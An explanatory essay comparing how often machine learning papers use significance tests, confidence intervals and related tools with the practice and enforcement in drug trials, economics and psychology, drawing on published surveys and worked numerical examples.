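# Why machine learning research makes less use of statistical inference than economics, psychology and medicine

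## What a machine learning experiment claims, and the tools for checking it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The field is largely experimental. A researcher proposes a new way of building such a program, tries it, and reports how well it did. Economists, psychologists and medical researchers usually apply statistical inference to results like these, which means drawing a conclusion that goes beyond the observed data, with a stated measure of uncertainty. Machine learning researchers often skip this step. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. How much the omission matters depends on what a reader takes the experiment to establish, which papers usually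 don't specify.

### The usual paper

Researchers start with a collection of examples whose answers they know, such as labelled photographs or exam questions with an answer key, and split it in two. On the training set, a program adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) until its answers come close to the known ones. The result is a trained model. Researchers use the rest of the data, the held-out test set, only to score the finished model, because a program can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them. A benchmark is a shared dataset and scoring rule on which many groups compare their models. The essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* summarises the method in four steps: split the data, allow anything on the training set, rank models on the test set, and let people compete.

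For example, the MNIST benchmark of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces its leaderboard from February 1999, where error rates range from 12.0% for a simple linear method to 0.7% for the best entry. A neural network called LeNet-4 has an error rate of 1.1%, and its successor LeNet-5 has 0.95%.

A paper that introduces a new method has a smaller table of the same sort. The researchers train their method, train or look up existing methods to compare it with (the baselines), score everything on the test set, and print the best number in bold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that they do not necessarily test whether the winning margin is statistically significant. Their text then describes the new method as "state of the art". At major conferences, the share of papers with that phrase in the abstract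 often exceeds 30%, according to the position paper *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026).

Suppose a table gives a new method 81% and the best baseline 80% on a test of 1,000 questions. The new method differs from the baseline in two ways: its network has an extra layer, and it uses a new schedule for the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step of training). A reader might draw four conclusions from this result. Each has its own rival explanation, and researchers use a different tool to rule out each one.

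| What a reader may conclude | What else could produce the same table | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| This trained model is better on this kind of data | Luck in which questions landed in the test | Significance test or confidence interval |
| The method reliably produces better models | A lucky training run | Repeated training |
| The extra layer causes the gain | The other change, or more careful tuning | Ablation study |
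| The result survives other reasonable choices | A favourable pick of datasets, scoring rule or averaging method | Sensitivity analysis |

The conclusion that matters depends on the reader. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, uses the example of software that spots malaria parasites in blood cells. A clinic that will install one finished program needs to know whether that program beats the alternatives. A researcher who proposes a new way of training such programs needs to know whether the method would still do better with different training images, and perhaps on tasks unrelated to malaria.

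### The noise in a score

Miller treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that the test could have contained. A model's score on the sample will differ somewhat from its score on the whole pool, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. If each answer counts as simply right or wrong, and the model gets a share *p* right out of *n* questions, the standard error is

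$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000, or about 1.3 percentage points.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. The "95%" means that if someone repeatedly drew new sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score.

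The new method's 81% is well inside that range, but comparing the two models requires an interval for the difference between their scores. Both scores are noisy, so the difference is noisier than either. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 1.8 points. The 95% interval for the one-point lead runs from about −2.5 to +4.5 points, so the new model could be somewhat worse or a good deal better.

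A significance test expresses the same information differently. It gives the p-value, which is how often a difference at least this large would appear if there were no real difference. Here the p-value is about 0.57, so two equally good models would differ by a point or more in more than half of such comparisons. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

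A p-value of 0.57 is no evidence that the two models are equally good, though. The test may just be too small to tell. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size, and if the new model truly had a one-point advantage, a test of 1,000 questions would return a significant result only about 9% of the time. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would take roughly 25,000 questions, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. (These figures treat the two scores as independent. When both models answer the same questions, a paired test, which compares them question by question, usually needs fewer.)

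With MNIST's 10,000 test images, the same arithmetic gives a standard error of about 0.1 points for each of the two LeNet scores. LeNet-5's lead of 0.15 points was still only about one standard error of the difference between the two scores.

The formula is reasonably accurate in practice, except on small test sets. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeatedly redrew the training and test data for three classification tasks, with test sets of 277, 872 and 10,000 examples. The scores varied about as much as a formula of this kind predicts. But in the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals with Fewer than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer et al. (2025) found that error bars of this type are usually far too narrow for small test sets. The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical result behind the 1.96 rule.

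### From one model to the method

A confidence interval for the difference between two trained models' scores does not show whether the same method would win if both models were trained again, because training is partly random. The weights start from random values and the examples are shuffled, and a number called the random seed fixes these choices. The same recipe with a different seed gives a slightly different model and score. Reimers and Gurevych (2018) warned in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* that even a statistically significant gap between two trained models has a high risk of being due to chance rather than a better training method.

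Researchers can check whether a higher score is due to the random seed by training each method several times, with a new seed each time, and comparing the two spreads of scores. If five runs of the new method and five runs of the baseline all score between 79 and 81, the 81 in the table came from a lucky seed.

Seeds account for only part of the variation in scores. Bouthillier and colleagues found that random starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance as redrawing the data. Searching for good hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the program does not learn in training, added about as much variance as the starting weights. The total variation was about the size of a typical step between successive published records on two benchmarks. Some of those steps were real improvements, but readers can't tell which ones from a table of single scores.

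Suppose the new method does reliably score higher. The researchers will probably credit the extra layer, especially if the paper's title mentions it. An ablation study removes or disables parts of a system to see what each contributes. In the example, it means training two more versions, one with only the extra layer and one with only the new schedule. If the version with only the schedule also reaches 81%, the layer did not improve the score. The scores in an ablation table are noisy too, so a half-point drop on 1,000 questions after a single training run is weak evidence that a part matters.

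Machine learning papers are often criticised for crediting an improvement to the wrong cause. An installment of *Research for Practice*, a column in *ACM Queue*, lists this among four worrying patterns in the field's papers and gives the example of papers that emphasise unnecessary changes to a network when the gain came from hyperparameter tuning. A new system can also look better because the baseline was poorly tuned. The position paper *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 study in which an older type of language network, once properly tuned, outperformed more recent designs. An ablation of the new system alone would not reveal this, so researchers also need to put comparable effort into tuning the baseline.

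Checking the remaining conclusion, that the result holds under other reasonable choices, requires a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a conclusion changes when assumptions or analysis choices change. Researchers choose the datasets, the scoring rule and how to average across tasks, and other choices may be just as defensible. Herrmann and colleagues describe a comparison of methods for predicting survival times by researchers who were not promoting a method of their own. In that comparison, any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on such choices.

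Oh looked for the same fragility in public leaderboards, using the top 20 or so models on each of ten benchmarks. For every pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average also had a lead that was more than trivial relative to the variation between tasks, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and would stay ahead if any fifth of the datasets were removed. Oh counted a pair as fragile if it failed at least one check, and more than half did. This rule is strict, since a model can be better on average and still lose most tasks by a little. In a small sensitivity analysis on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Oh varied the three cut-offs one at a time, and the fragile share stayed above 30%.

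### Disagreement about "underuse"

Some researchers reject the judgment that machine learning underuses these tools. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), the machine learning researcher Ben Recht argues that significance tests and error bars have nothing interesting to offer the field and would have held it back. Recht considers sampling luck a smaller problem than systematic error, such as a benchmark that differs from the way people use a model. He argues that readers who doubt a result can run the code, so a better rule would be to require open code, data and models. In an earlier post, *Standard error of what now* (2025), Recht discusses a mathematics benchmark with only 15 questions and recommends just looking at the answers.

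In the same post, Recht accepts that it is good to check whether a randomised training procedure gives a stable result, so he does not reject every tool in the table above. The dispute is mostly over tests and intervals, and over whether conferences should require them.

Jessica Hullman, who studies how people reason with uncertain data, argued in the comments under *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) that the problem is the conclusions authors draw. There would be little to object to if a paper reported only that a method won in a couple of scenarios, but papers tend to imply that the new method should replace whatever came before. In the same thread, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that language models would benefit from new statistical ideas but plainly do not need them to succeed.

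Hullman also worried that statistics could lend "a guise of rigor" to weak work. Misreading the p-value is one way this can happen. Even *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, wrongly says that with a threshold of 0.05, one in 20 of the differences flagged as significant will not be. The threshold actually sets the share of comparisons *without* a real difference that are flagged anyway. Suppose researchers try 100 new methods on tests of 1,000 questions, and ten of the methods are truly one point better while the rest are no better at all. Four or five of the 90 that are no better will show a significant difference by luck. With power at 9%, only about one of the ten better methods will, so most of the flagged differences will be false positives.

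A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. Williams repeats the American Statistical Association's caution that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. On a test of a million questions, a lead of a fifth of a percentage point would easily be significant. Williams therefore wants researchers to also report an effect size, a measure of how big the difference is.

If a researcher runs ten independent analyses and there is no real effect in any of them, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 40%. Preregistration, publicly recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results, guards against reporting only that one. Gelman finds it valuable for the science but would not make it compulsory.

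Arawjo describes a newer kind of misuse. Many researchers now have a language model grade the outputs of other systems, check that its grades mostly agree with those of human raters, and then run significance tests on the model's grades. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a model judge was in "substantial agreement" with people, yet the test on its grades showed a highly significant difference that was not real. The judge was biased, and a test on its raw grades accounts only for random variation in the sample. This is the systematic error that Recht worries about, but Arawjo's remedy is more statistics. People grade a small part of the outputs, and researchers use those grades to estimate the judge's bias and correct the test for it.

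## How often machine learning papers use statistical inference

The evidence on how often machine learning papers use statistical inference comes from a small number of surveys. In each one, researchers read or searched the papers from one conference or subfield and noted which ones reported a test, an interval or another measure of uncertainty. In most surveys, fewer than half the papers did. But the researchers counted different things, so it is hard to say whether people in the field test their results less than they used to.

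Machine learning researchers publish much of their main work at conferences instead of in journals. The best-known general conferences are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

### ICML around 2000

In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) reviewed the 491 papers that ICML accepted from 1999 to 2003. In 174 of them, researchers compared at least two methods by accuracy or a similar score, usually on several datasets. Demšar recorded how these papers compared the methods overall. The percentages below are shares of these 174 papers, broken down by year.

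| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers comparing methods | 19 | 45 | 25 | 31 | 54 |
| Any overall comparison | 53% | 44% | 44% | 26% | 45% |
| t-test between two methods | 16% | 11% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| t-tests of one method against the others | 5% | 11% | 16% | 3% | 7% |
| t-tests between all pairs of methods | 16% | 13% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Count of statistically significant wins | 16% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 6% |
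| Standard deviations or confidence intervals | 32% | 42% | 48% | 42% | 19% |

In a typical year, between a quarter and a half of the papers made some overall comparison of methods. This includes averaging a method's scores over all datasets and counting how many datasets each method won, neither of which measures uncertainty. The t-test, which compares an average difference with its standard error, was almost the only significance test used.

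Over the five years, between 13% and 34% of the papers used a test in their overall comparison. Demšar does not give a single figure, and a paper can appear in several rows of the table. The upper limit therefore adds up the four rows that involve a test, and the lower limit counts only the largest of the four in each year.

Demšar advises some caution with the figures because some papers did not describe their procedures clearly. The yearly samples are also small, and in 1999 each paper accounts for five percentage points.

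Many of the tests were poor. Researchers often ran a separate t-test on every pair of methods, which makes it more likely that some difference will appear significant by chance. Only a few papers a year used the Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows.

Still, researchers at the time considered testing normal. In 2006, Drummond wrote in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that statistical tests had become "firmly entrenched" and that any paper with a reasonable expectation of publication included them. In the usual experiment, as Drummond describes it, researchers trained two algorithms on some datasets from the UCI collection, a public store of benchmark data, and ran a test on each dataset. They judged the algorithm with more significant wins to be the better one. According to Drummond, testing was not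 a priority in the field's early days, but the emphasis on it grew after 1988, when an editorial in the journal *Machine Learning* called for more attention to performance.

Drummond wanted tests to matter less, so he had some reason to overstate how widely researchers accepted them. But Demšar, who wanted more and better tests, also wrote that researchers had long considered statistical evaluation an essential part of validating a new method. Their agreement is good evidence that researchers were expected to use tests.

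The ICML counts suggest that many authors ignored it. In four of the five years, more than half of the papers that compared methods made no overall comparison. Part of the mismatch could come from differing definitions. A paper that ran a statistical test on each dataset but drew no overall conclusion would fit Drummond's description and might not appear in Demšar's rows.

### NeurIPS and ICLR in 2017

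In *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed the 2017 NeurIPS papers in the style of a medical systematic review, with fixed criteria and at least two readers for each paper. From 679 papers, they selected 121 that proposed a new method for supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers). They left out papers that dealt only with other kinds of learning or with data such as time series. They checked whether each selected paper included every step needed to argue that its method works, but deliberately did not check whether the statistics were correct.

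Only 3% of the papers, about four, formally compared the new method with its baselines, for example with a significance test. Confidence intervals appeared in 32%, but none of these papers explained the calculation or cited a source for it. A reader who sees "81 ± 0.5" in such a paper cannot tell whether 0.5 is the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions or the spread of scores over several training runs. The 32% is therefore better read as the share of papers that printed some kind of range.

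Only 55% of the papers compared the new method with a state-of-the-art baseline, and 91% did not report an uninformed baseline, which shows how well a program would do by guessing.

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, searched the text of the 194 papers at ICLR 2017 for nine terms connected with statistical testing, including "p-value", "t-test" and "significance level". They found at least one of these terms in 11 papers, and "confidence interval" also in 11. Some papers may have contained both, so the total is between 11 and 22 papers, or 6% to 11%. The number was low even though 174 of the papers had a section with "experiment" in its heading.

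A keyword search misses a paper that contains "p < 0.05" but none of the nine terms, and it counts a paper that mentions a t-test only in passing. Bajgar and colleagues call their survey rough and limited.

They also looked at papers on two reading-comprehension benchmarks. More than ten papers had reported scores on the Children's Book Test, and none used a statistical test or a confidence interval. Most gave only the score of the best single model, without the number of models trained to get it. None of the four ICLR 2017 papers that used the other benchmark, SQuAD, reported a statistical test, a confidence interval or even an average over several training runs.

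### Machine translation from 2010 to 2020

The best evidence of change over time comes from machine translation, because one team applied the same criteria to eleven years of papers. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences, with yearly samples of 40 (2011) to 115 (2019). Each paper compared the quality of at least two translation systems. Marie and colleagues counted a paper as testing if it reported any kind of significance test on the difference between automatic scores, even for one comparison.

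The share of the papers that reported a test peaked at 65.0% in 2011. It fell sharply after 2016, and the large majority of papers since then have reported none.

Over the same period, researchers began copying their competitors' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the competing systems. This was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of the papers did it in 2019 and 2020. Copying rules out the usual significance tests, which need both systems' translations of each sentence, because an earlier paper usually reports only a final score. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because most papers in 2019 and 2020 did not copy scores and could have included a test.

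Without significance tests, researchers judged an improvement by the size of the gap between scores. Marie and colleagues showed the risk of this using BLEU, which measures how closely a program's output matches a human translation and was used in almost 99% of the papers they surveyed. In the output of a strong Japanese-to-English system, they replaced a single sentence with one word fragment repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7, partly because BLEU penalises excess length. In most papers in the field, a gap of about one point is enough to call one system better. But a significance test found no significant difference between the two outputs, because the whole drop came from one sentence.

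### Language models, medical images and graphs

The 16% figure that Arawjo cites comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The study started from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models. Of these, 16.0% (about 71 papers) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

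This criterion is looser than the one for the NeurIPS papers because either an interval or a test was enough. The papers also differ in purpose. They introduce a new benchmark and usually score existing models on it, so there is less need to show that one model beats another. The judgments were also somewhat inconsistent. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from chance.

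Reporting is also often incomplete in medical imaging, where a wrong conclusion could affect patients. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) covers papers from the 2023 conference of the MICCAI society, a leading venue for the field. Some of the papers are on classifying images, for example as healthy or diseased, and others are on segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour in a scan). More than half reported no measure of uncertainty. Among those that did, only 12% of classification papers and 1% of segmentation papers gave a confidence interval. The most common measure was the standard deviation, which is how far scores typically lie from their average, but only five segmentation papers and no classification papers reported one for an independent test set.

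The trend is different in graph learning, the study of data that form networks, such as molecules or social ties. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. He counted a paper as reporting standard deviations if more than 30% of its results had one. The share rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since. His software recovered only 64% of the results in ten papers that he checked by hand, but 99% of the results it extracted were correct. The sample leaves out papers without a freely available source file.

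### Has testing declined?

The reported share of papers using statistical inference was 65% for machine translation papers in 2011, 3% for NeurIPS papers in 2017 and 16% for language-model benchmark papers up to 2024. These percentages do not establish a decline, because each covers a different kind of paper and uses a different definition of using statistical inference. They would differ even if researchers' habits had not changed.

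Machine translation is the only field with direct evidence of a decline, because the same people applied the same definition throughout. For machine learning in general, the closest match is between the ICML papers of 1999 to 2003 and the NeurIPS papers of 2017. Researchers read both sets of papers instead of searching for keywords, and most of the papers dealt with supervised learning. Between 13% and 34% of the ICML papers used a test in their overall comparison, against 3% of the NeurIPS papers. Even 13% is about three standard errors above the NeurIPS figure, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the two conferences may have had different habits, and Demšar may have accepted procedures that the researchers who read the NeurIPS papers would have rejected. Formal testing has probably declined, but it is uncertain by how much.

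Reporting of standard deviations and confidence intervals shows no such decline. Just over a third of the ICML papers reported one or the other, and 32% of the NeurIPS papers reported what their reviewers counted as confidence intervals. The share of graph learning papers that reported standard deviations more than doubled. Researchers also shared code and data more often, so a drop in testing does not mean they became less careful in every respect.

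A standard deviation is only an input to statistical inference. To get the standard error of an average score, a reader has to divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs. A standard deviation of one point gives a standard error of 0.5 points after four runs and 0.2 points after 25. Ritzert found that papers often give the number of runs in the appendix, in wording too varied for small language models to extract it reliably. He assumed four runs where he had no number.

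Ritzert used these numbers to run the tests that many authors had not. He compared the scores that papers gave for existing methods with the scores that earlier papers had reported for the same methods. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method had a significantly better score in an earlier paper, which suggests that many baselines look weaker than they should. The figure is probably too high because Ritzert did not correct for the large number of comparisons and treated any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation.

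The mix of papers has also changed. If a subfield where testing was always rare grew quickly, the average rate of testing across the field would fall even if no group of researchers had stopped testing. None of the surveys follows all of machine learning over time, so they cannot separate this effect from a real change in habits.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

These surveys do not show how often an ordinary paper at ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR uses a statistical test today. Bean and colleagues covered only benchmark papers up to 2024, and Ritzert's count covers only graph learning. NeurIPS requires authors to answer a checklist question about statistical significance, but the answers are self-reported.

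Even less information is available about the companies that build the largest models. They publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines such scores with results from public leaderboards and outside evaluators. Of 50,461 records, 96.5% lack at least one of the basic details needed to reproduce the score. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these details, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

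The zero may partly reflect gaps in the records, which come from automatic converters, leaderboards and volunteers that could have missed details a company published elsewhere. The details also concern reproducibility, so they are weak evidence of how many developers report intervals or tests. Readers usually cannot compare one measurement with another, because only one party has reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark.

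Oh names two public leaderboards as exceptions to what he considers the general practice, because they report uncertainty. Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers, publishes confidence intervals with its ratings. FEV-Bench, a forecasting benchmark, gives intervals for how often one model beats another, and these often show that the leading models are too close to tell apart. According to Arawjo, the common industry evaluation tools Weave and promptfoo had no feature for measuring uncertainty as of September 2026.

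A new survey would also have to check what data the tests were run on. Arawjo lists papers from artificial intelligence, language processing and human-computer interaction that report uncorrected tests on grades given by a language model. A survey that counted every paper with a p-value as good practice would include these.

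## How economics, psychology and medicine enforce their standards

Economists, psychologists and medical researchers report statistical tests and intervals partly because others can reject their work if they don't. A regulator can keep a new drug off the market. In economics and psychology, journal editors and the referees who advise them hold most of the power. Medicine has the most detailed rules, many of which apply before a trial enrols its first patient. It also has the best evidence on whether such rules change what researchers report.

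### Drug approval

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Since 1962, companies have had to show that a drug is effective as well as safe. Congress added the effectiveness requirement after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The law calls for "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, explains what evidence meets this standard.

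Some patients recover without treatment, and others feel better because they expect to. A trial therefore needs a control group, which usually receives a placebo, an existing drug or no treatment. Investigators normally assign patients to the groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance and in the treatment they receive. Where possible, they also keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the new drug.

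Investigators must also name in advance their method of analysis and the trial's primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether it succeeded, such as survival time. A heart trial might record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen blood tests. Because they have named the endpoint beforehand, investigators cannot present whichever of these happened to improve as the purpose of the trial.

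The choice of endpoint also affects how many patients the trial needs. Suppose 10% of patients die under the existing treatment, and investigators want to detect a drop to 8%. They need about 3,200 patients in each group for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold. With 1,000 in each, the power would be only about 35%. Ethics committees and funders usually ask for this calculation before a trial starts, because a trial that is too small exposes patients to risk with little prospect of an answer.

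The FDA long relied on two pivotal trials for each drug. According to *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of looking effective in one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of doing so in two. Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, and Prasad, who ran its centre for biological products, nevertheless announced that the default would become one trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory data on how the drug works. They wrote that a pivotal trial can cost 30 to 150 million dollars, and that a second one doesn't help if both have a poor control group. The 6 in 10,000 figure assumes that the two trials go wrong independently, which isn't true of trials with the same design flaw.

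The announcement partly formalized existing practice. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined all new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies had fallen to one in 2017. He worries that the evidence on safety and effectiveness is now weaker. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior FDA officials raised a different concern, about how the agency's leaders had developed and announced the policy.

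### Trial registration

Doctors learn about drugs largely from journals, and companies could once leave a disappointing trial unpublished or report a more favorable outcome. Registration makes both easier to spot. Investigators record the trial and its design in a public database before they begin, and anyone can later compare the entry with the published paper.

Journal editors were the first to push for trial registration. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) began requiring trials to be registered before patients enrol (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007, *Clinical trial registration*). The current rule, in ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, requires registration by the time the first patient consents to take part. Editors who follow it will not consider a paper on a trial that missed this deadline, and investigators cannot fix the omission by registering after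 the trial.

A 2007 US law, the FDA Amendments Act, then required the sponsors of many trials to register them on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov and post the results there. The site had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, most fall outside the law, including the earliest drug trials and studies of behavioural treatments.

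Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared the results of 55 large trials from before and after registration became normal. The trials tested drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, and the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which were registered in advance, two (8%) did.

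In 12 of the 25 later trials, a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome improved significantly. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the share among the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop in the share of trials showing a benefit. A shift from placebos to effective treatments as the comparison does not explain it, because the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000, 64% after). Earlier trials more often used an outcome that is easier to shift, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, but that does not account for the drop either. Among the trials in their tables whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event such as a stroke, seven of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and one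 of 21 did afterwards.

Registration may explain only part of the difference. In this sample it coincides exactly with the year 2000, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around then. For example, if ordinary care for heart patients had improved, a new drug would have had less room to help.

The 2007 law seems to have reduced the hiding of bad results. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers 142 trials of neuropsychiatric drugs. Of the 101 trials that preceded the law, 72 were positive, and all of them appeared in a journal without a misleading interpretation. Of the 29 that were not positive, ten never appeared in a journal and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation. Sponsors registered all 41 trials that came under the law and posted their results. Six of these were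 not positive, and all six appeared in a journal, one with a misleading interpretation. Six is a small number, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the improvement in how sponsors handled trials that were not positive.

Elsewhere compliance has been patchy. *Registration of published randomized trials* combines 19 studies of 5,144 trials and estimates that the share of published randomised trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015, ten years after the editors adopted their policy.

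*Reporting bias in clinical trials* reports that the authorities had rarely acted against sponsors that broke the law, although unpaid fines had mounted to more than $5 billion. A sponsor that ignores a warning receives a formal notice of noncompliance and has 30 days to respond. After that, the maximum fine is $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, and FDA can also seek an injunction or criminal prosecution. By July 2026, the list of notices on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page had eight names and no fines. FDA sent letters to two more companies that October, Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

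Fines therefore probably do little to explain the full compliance in the neuropsychiatric sample. All of those trials supported an application to FDA, so their sponsors had good reason to satisfy it. Universities that run trials without seeking drug approval have less incentive to comply. A 2022 government audit found that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, had not ensured that all the trials it paid for met the reporting rules. The agency has since sent more than 300 letters.

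### Economics

Economists can rarely run experiments on inflation or unemployment, so they have long disagreed about what a significance test on economic data can show. *Statistical Significance Testing in Economics* (Peden and Sprenger, 2021) traces the dispute to the 1930s, when the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen tested equations for the business cycle in a study for the League of Nations. John Maynard Keynes replied that the results probably had no value. In his view, a test of one cause means little unless the economist knows all the other relevant causes and can measure them.

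Milton Friedman objected that Tinbergen had tried many versions of his equations and kept those that fit best. An ordinary significance test on the same data could not account for that search, so Friedman wanted the equations tested on new data. Machine learning researchers keep a held-out test set for much the same reason.

In the early 1970s computers became fast enough for economists to search easily through many versions of an analysis. Before that, they had waited weeks or months for a single result. In 1983 Edward Leamer argued in "Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics" that many published conclusions depended on the exact details of unrealistic assumptions. He wanted economists to report how their results change under different assumptions, which is a form of sensitivity analysis.

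From the 1990s on, many economists also looked for situations that resemble an experiment. David Card and Alan Krueger, for example, compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, which had not. If employment in the two states would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference between the changes in each state shows the effect of the higher wage. Referees concentrate on whether that assumption is plausible, and a small p-value does not make up for a comparison group they find unconvincing.

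Refereeing at leading economics journals often takes a year or more and several rounds of revision. Referees ask whether the result holds when the authors drop a region, add a control variable or measure the outcome differently, and authors report the answers in robustness tables, which can fill a long appendix. Many journals also require replication files (the data and code behind the results). Since 2019, staff at the American Economic Association have checked before publication that these files reproduce the paper's numbers. Economics has no regulator like the FDA, so an author who fails at any of these stages usually faces delay or rejection by the journal.

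These demands have not stopped economists from steering results towards significance. Peden and Sprenger cite a 2016 study by Brodeur and colleagues, which found that published p-values cluster just on the significant side of the threshold and again among clearly non-significant results, with too few in between. If journals simply preferred smaller p-values, there would be fewer non-significant results but no gap in the middle. The gap suggests that researchers reworked borderline analyses until they fell on one side or the other. Editors may account for some of the gap, because a clear absence of an effect is easier to publish than an ambiguous result.

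Economists also confuse statistical significance with importance. In 1996 Deirdre McCloskey and Stephen Ziliak reported that 70% of the papers they examined in the *American Economic Review* did not distinguish between the two. In one example, pill A takes off 10 pounds on average with a standard error of 5, and pill B takes off 3 pounds with a standard error of 1. Pill B has the smaller p-value, but most dieters would prefer pill A. Some economists replied that an effect size alone hides the uncertainty. A confidence interval shows both the size of the effect and its uncertainty, with a range of roughly 0 to 20 pounds for pill A and 1 to 5 for pill B.

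Preregistration has met more resistance in economics than in medicine. The economist Benjamin Olken gave it a mixed assessment in 2015. A plan written in advance suits a controlled trial with a few outcomes, but economists often search large, complicated datasets for hidden mechanisms. Often these datasets are already public, so economists cannot easily prove that they wrote the plan before looking at the data. There is also less evidence in economics than in medicine that the field's rules made its findings more reliable, and Leamer himself was unimpressed when he reviewed economics' progress in 2010.

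### Psychology

Psychologists can run experiments, but usually on limited numbers of people and with rough measurements. Many of their theories predict only that one group will score higher than another, not by how much. A statistically significant difference in the predicted direction therefore counted as confirmation, and journals published it. Nonsignificant results mostly stayed in researchers' files, which psychologists call the file drawer effect.

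This filter distorts the record even when every researcher is honest. Suppose a treatment raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and psychologists test it on two groups of 20 people. Only about 15% of such experiments will find a statistically significant difference. The observed difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, so the estimated effect in every experiment that passes the filter will be more than twice the real one.

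Researchers also chose what to report so that their results would be published. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting. They also describe well-known findings that later did not hold up, including the claim that a powerful pose builds confidence and an article's evidence for extrasensory perception.

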